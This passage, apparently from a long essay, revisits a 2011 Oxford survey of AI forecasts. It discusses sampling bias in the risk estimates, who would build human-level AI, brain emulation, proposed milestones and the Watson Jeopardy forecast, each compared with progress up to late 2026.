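Müller and Bostrom attributed the large differences between their groups to a divide between "theoretical" and "technical" people. But they counted the AGI attendees as theoretical, even though they also say that the vast majority of these attendees do technical work. A divide by conference fits equally well. The two more worried groups had been to conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and the other two had not. Weighted by group size, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 22% among the 115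 people from those conferences and 7% among the other 55. The overall mean of 18% is closer to 22% mainly because two thirds of the respondents came from the conferences.

Self-selection can have even larger effects. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event began, their median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median, although the wording differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of a group with views common in the AI safety community gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 38% of the AI researchers gave it at least a 10% chance.

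The 2011 answers probably overstate how worried AI researchers in general were. But some people outside FHI's circle were worried too. The most-cited authors, most of whom probably did not know Müller or Bostrom, gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. In Michie's 1972 poll, more than thirty years before FHI existed, about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

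Critics have made a similar charge against AI Impacts, which has received money from funders concerned about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Her best evidence is that people who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Such people are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed.

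However, Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about the risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. This may explain some of the concern among the 2011 respondents, who had thought about the subject a great deal. Studying the arguments could make people more worried, which would be a reason to take the 2011 answers more seriously, or worried people could be more likely to study the arguments, which would be a reason to discount those answers. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

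Some objections would remain even with a better sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey partly because some questions assumed that HLMI would be built. The Oxford question also assumed this, so the two respondents who thought HLMI impossible had to either skip it or describe the consequences of something they believed could never happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part in the 2023 survey, regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The 2011 form did not specify this either, so two people could both write 20% for the worst outcome while imagining completely different events.

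More specific questions can produce forecasts that people can check on a fixed date, unlike forecasts about the "ultimate consequences" of HLMI. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid.

### The authors' own views

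Sandberg and Bostrom did not give their own probability of catastrophe in either the 2008 or the 2011 report. According to their 2011 summary, participants thought that the consequences might be catastrophic, with "great disagreement and uncertainty about this", and that radically positive outcomes were also possible.

Bostrom was more direct in the paper with Müller. They wrote that they knew of no compelling reason to think that AI progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. They concluded that people should study the risks before such systems exist. This argument hardly depends on the survey, since it would be about as strong with the most-cited authors' 8% as with the AGI group's 24%.

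In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery and considers what happens to people now alive if nobody builds it, which the 2011 question left out.

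## Who would build it, what it would be like and what would signal it

The second question on the form was what type of organisation would be first to develop HLMI, assuming that somebody could. The most common answers were industry, academia and the military or government. Respondents generally gave smaller probabilities to the other three options (a small independent group or individual, an open source project, and "other"). Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a large organisation was more likely than a small project to develop it first.

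### Industry, academia or the state

Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference among the top three. The poll was too small to rank them, so respondents may still have thought some more likely than others. If the gap between a person's probabilities for industry and academia typically varied by 30 percentage points from one respondent to the next, the average gap across 35 respondents would have a standard error of 30/√35 ≈ 5 points. It would need to exceed about 10 points to be significant, so industry could have averaged 34% and academia 25% without the difference being significant.

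The options also overlapped. One person wrote the finance industry under "other", although "industry" was already an option. Another thought HLMI might emerge by accident from a narrow AI project, which could fall under any of the other five options. DeepMind was a newly founded company in 2011, so it could have counted as industry or as a small independent group.

By late 2026 industry was far ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November came from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's model also came first on a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026), where its main rivals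 came from Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

The respondents who favoured academia look wrong so far, probably because few universities can afford enough computing power. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 36-fold every three years. The low probabilities for open source projects look more accurate. The most capable models are the least transparent, and their makers increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the data sets.

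The military and government option is harder to assess. One participant noted that government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom added that states would presumably move quickly to turn private breakthroughs that seemed strategically important into state-controlled projects. If so, a government could finish first even if a company led until the last year or two, so we can't infer much about this option from the current ranking.

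Governments already fund some of the work. According to Quartz, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Funding a company, however, involves much less state control than taking over its research.

### How much like a brain

The fifth question was how similar the first HLMI would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight circled "extremely close to biology" (meaning whole brain emulation), twelve "substantially inspired by biology" and twelve "completely artificial". The form's analogy for the last option was that artificial brains are to human brains as planes are to birds.

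These numbers are compatible with an even split, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted. An even split would put about 10.67 people in each group. The chi-squared test takes the gap between each actual count and the expected one, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = (8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + 2 × (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 ≈ 1.0.

If the three options were equally popular in a larger population, about 61% of samples of 32 would differ from an even split at least as much as this one does. The answers are also consistent with many uneven splits. For example, if 15% of that population favoured emulation, 50% a brain-inspired design and 35% an artificial one, about one sample in five would differ from those shares at least as much as this one does.

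The form asked only for the most likely option, so eight votes out of 32 for emulation do not amount to a 25% probability. Someone who gave emulation a 30% chance and the others 35% each would not have circled it. The hosts had written a roadmap for whole brain emulation, and their guests may have taken the idea more seriously than most AI researchers did. At the AGI-09 conference two years earlier, respondents strongly favoured designs that combined several approaches, though they had a longer list of methods to choose from.

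### Where brain emulation stands

In 2026 emulation is far behind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. By their definition, an emulation must produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at a chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to produce the right outputs. To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and then run a model that fits both.

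None of these steps is complete for any mammal. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, even in a worm. As of 2025, the largest dense wiring map from a mouse covered a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of its brain. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, which has up to 100 million neurons, would cost up to $10 billion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

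The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains why nobody has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess or fit these. The creator of the Beat Saber video admitted that the fly was overtrained on one track and didn't generalise to others.

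A more serious attempt has similar gaps. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons connected to a simulated body. The virtual fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean off virtual dust and then eats. However, a small number of neurons steer the body through separate controllers that imitate how real flies behave, and the team chose some links between brain and body by hand. The model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

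Mammals add further difficulties. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what the fly brain does, whereas learning determines much of what the mammalian cortex does. In November 2025 researchers ran a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to the Allen Institute, which took part (Dueweke, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He said the result concerned technical feasibility and that making the model biologically realistic would take much more data.

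### Why neural networks are hard to classify

If HLMI grows out of today's models, the eight people who chose emulation will have been wrong, but it is not obvious which of the other two groups will have been right. Artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of the brain, with simple units that pass signals through connections of varying strength. That sounds like "substantially inspired by biology", but the networks ignore most of what is known about real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales from pure simulation to full emulation, and typical artificial networks come at or near the bottom because they have only one type of neuron and no real concept of time.

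Language models also resemble people in a way the survey form didn't cover. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can behave like people without working like brains. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. The analogy with birds and planes leaves this out, because engineers didn't make planes by training them on the behaviour of birds. Anyone scoring the answers has to decide first whether "similar" refers to a machine's origins, mechanism or behaviour.

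### Milestones

The fourth question asked for any milestone after which respondents would expect HLMI within five years. Sandberg and Bostrom list 24 answers, so up to 11 people probably left it blank. Kruel later asked AI researchers the same question.

Nine of the answers mention an animal. They include mouse-level machine intelligence, a "full dog emulation", a monkey emulation that performs as well as a monkey, and AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a crow. Three mention a child, either a toddler or a seven- to eight-year-old. Most of these people seem to have pictured AI advancing in stages from the level of simple animals to that of human adults, with the last few stages going quickly.

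Others named particular feats, such as an AI writing the world's best chess program. A few wanted an advance in understanding, such as agreement on the core algorithms of the human brain. One person answered "No", and another could not name a milestone with enough confidence.

Only one or two people named each of the first four milestones below, though several named some form of the last. Some of the milestones come from longer answers.

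| Milestone | Status in December 2026 | When HLMI should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | Met by 2025 | By about 2030 |
| AI mathematicians as good as the best humans | Met for solving problems, in 2026 | By about 2031 |
| A human-level AI researcher | Partly met | No deadline yet |
| Winning an Oxford Union-style debate | Partly met | No deadline yet |
| Emulating a mammal's brain | Not met | No deadline yet |

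**The Turing test.** UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen with nearly 500 participants. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The chats lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, interrogators picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

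By a common modern standard, a machine passes the Turing test if no more than about two thirds of interrogators identify it correctly. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without a character to play, as only 64% of interrogators identified it correctly. But the standard is quite weak. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results show only that AI can pass a very simple version of the test, at which people themselves do badly. Interrogators mistook even ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, which supports this objection.

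One respondent would have expected human-level machine intelligence within five years of either a machine passing the Turing test or the emulation of a primate's brain. Models have since passed the Turing test, so by that person's standard the five years have started. Another respondent also required logical reasoning and creative or critical thinking. Today's models can do much of that too, but the respondent did not say how much would be enough.

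**Mathematicians.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Most benchmark problems have known answers, but mathematicians earn their reputations by proving new results. By late 2026 AI had done that too, solving open problems that had defeated leading mathematicians. Mathematicians also choose good questions and build theories, so a strict reader could still call this milestone partly met. The respondent who named it listed four milestones and said that any one of them would be enough.

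**An AI researcher** is the milestone with the best case for leading to HLMI within five years, because it could cause progress as well as signal it. A machine that did AI research as well as people could run in many copies and help design its successor. Models already do parts of the work, but when Hong tested six on real tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, none met the standard for an employee. Those tasks involve studying AI systems more than building them, so they are an imperfect test. The AI Futures Project set a higher bar when it forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it did not think anyone had reached that bar by November 2026.

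"Winning an Oxford union-style debate" requires an actual win, so a machine could have the ability without ever meeting the condition. The speaker must answer interruptions and persuade a live audience, which then votes. The Turing test results are some evidence of the ability, since GPT-4.5 beat a human rival at convincing a judge that it was the human. But it did so in short text chats and argued only that one claim, so "partly met" is a generous verdict.

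One respondent's proposed signal was an uploaded mammal with "carefully observed, realistic behavior". The mouse cortex model doesn't qualify because it covers only part of the brain.

The two deadlines in the table are very early compared with the survey's 50% dates, the earliest of which was 2030 and most of which were 2040 or later. The people who named these milestones probably expected them to take much longer, though they may have been unusually optimistic. If they did expect a longer wait, they would now have to decide whether HLMI is closer than they thought or their milestone was a bad signal. The Turing test seems to have been a bad signal, because a machine can pass by imitating human mistakes and small talk. The progress in mathematics is harder to dismiss, though it concerns one profession rather than virtually all cognitive tasks.

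One respondent wrote that the milestone was "already passed", reasoning that nobody would otherwise have funded a discussion like the one at the conference. That answer implied HLMI by January 2016 at the latest, which did not happen.

### Watson

The last question was how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at the television quiz Jeopardy in broadcasts from 14 to 16 February. It was the only question whose answer everyone would know within weeks. Responses ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5% and a mean of 60.32%. In his blog post on the results, Sandberg called this "a fairly mild confidence in Watson".

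Watson won easily, with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reported that IBM's researchers thought the game could have been closer if Jennings had found one more clue that let a player bet on the answer. Watson also had a physical advantage because it could press the buzzer within about ten milliseconds when it was confident. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues.

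One respondent wrote that Watson had already won. Sandberg and Bostrom marked this as a mistake, because the person had confused the real contest with a practice match. On 13 January, Watson had beaten Jennings by $1,000 in a 15-question round in front of the press (Associated Press, 2011). But the respondent was right by accident, because Watson had also won the real contest by the time people at the conference filled in their forms on 16 January. Taping was due to start on 14 January, according to Engadget's *IBM's Watson supercomputer destroys all humans in Jeopardy practice round (video!)*, and the players kept the result secret until the broadcast.

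A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1. Lower scores are better. The median forecast scores (1 − 0.645)² ≈ 0.126, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The most confident respondent scores 0.01 and the least confident 0.49.

The result doesn't show that the group was good at forecasting or that it was too cautious. Watson had won about 65% of roughly 100 test matches, a record IBM would not disclose at the time, according to the Associated Press. If its chances against the two champions were similar, the group's 64.5% was almost exactly right, and the person who said 90% was overconfident despite getting a much better score.

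A group with no insight that always said 50% would also see a single win half the time. Suppose a group forecasts 64.5% for many separate events and is right about the chances. Its average score will be 0.645 × 0.355 ≈ 0.229, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, and each individual score will be either 0.126 or 0.416. The group's expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 175 such events. Having 35 respondents doesn't reduce that number, because they were all forecasting the same match.
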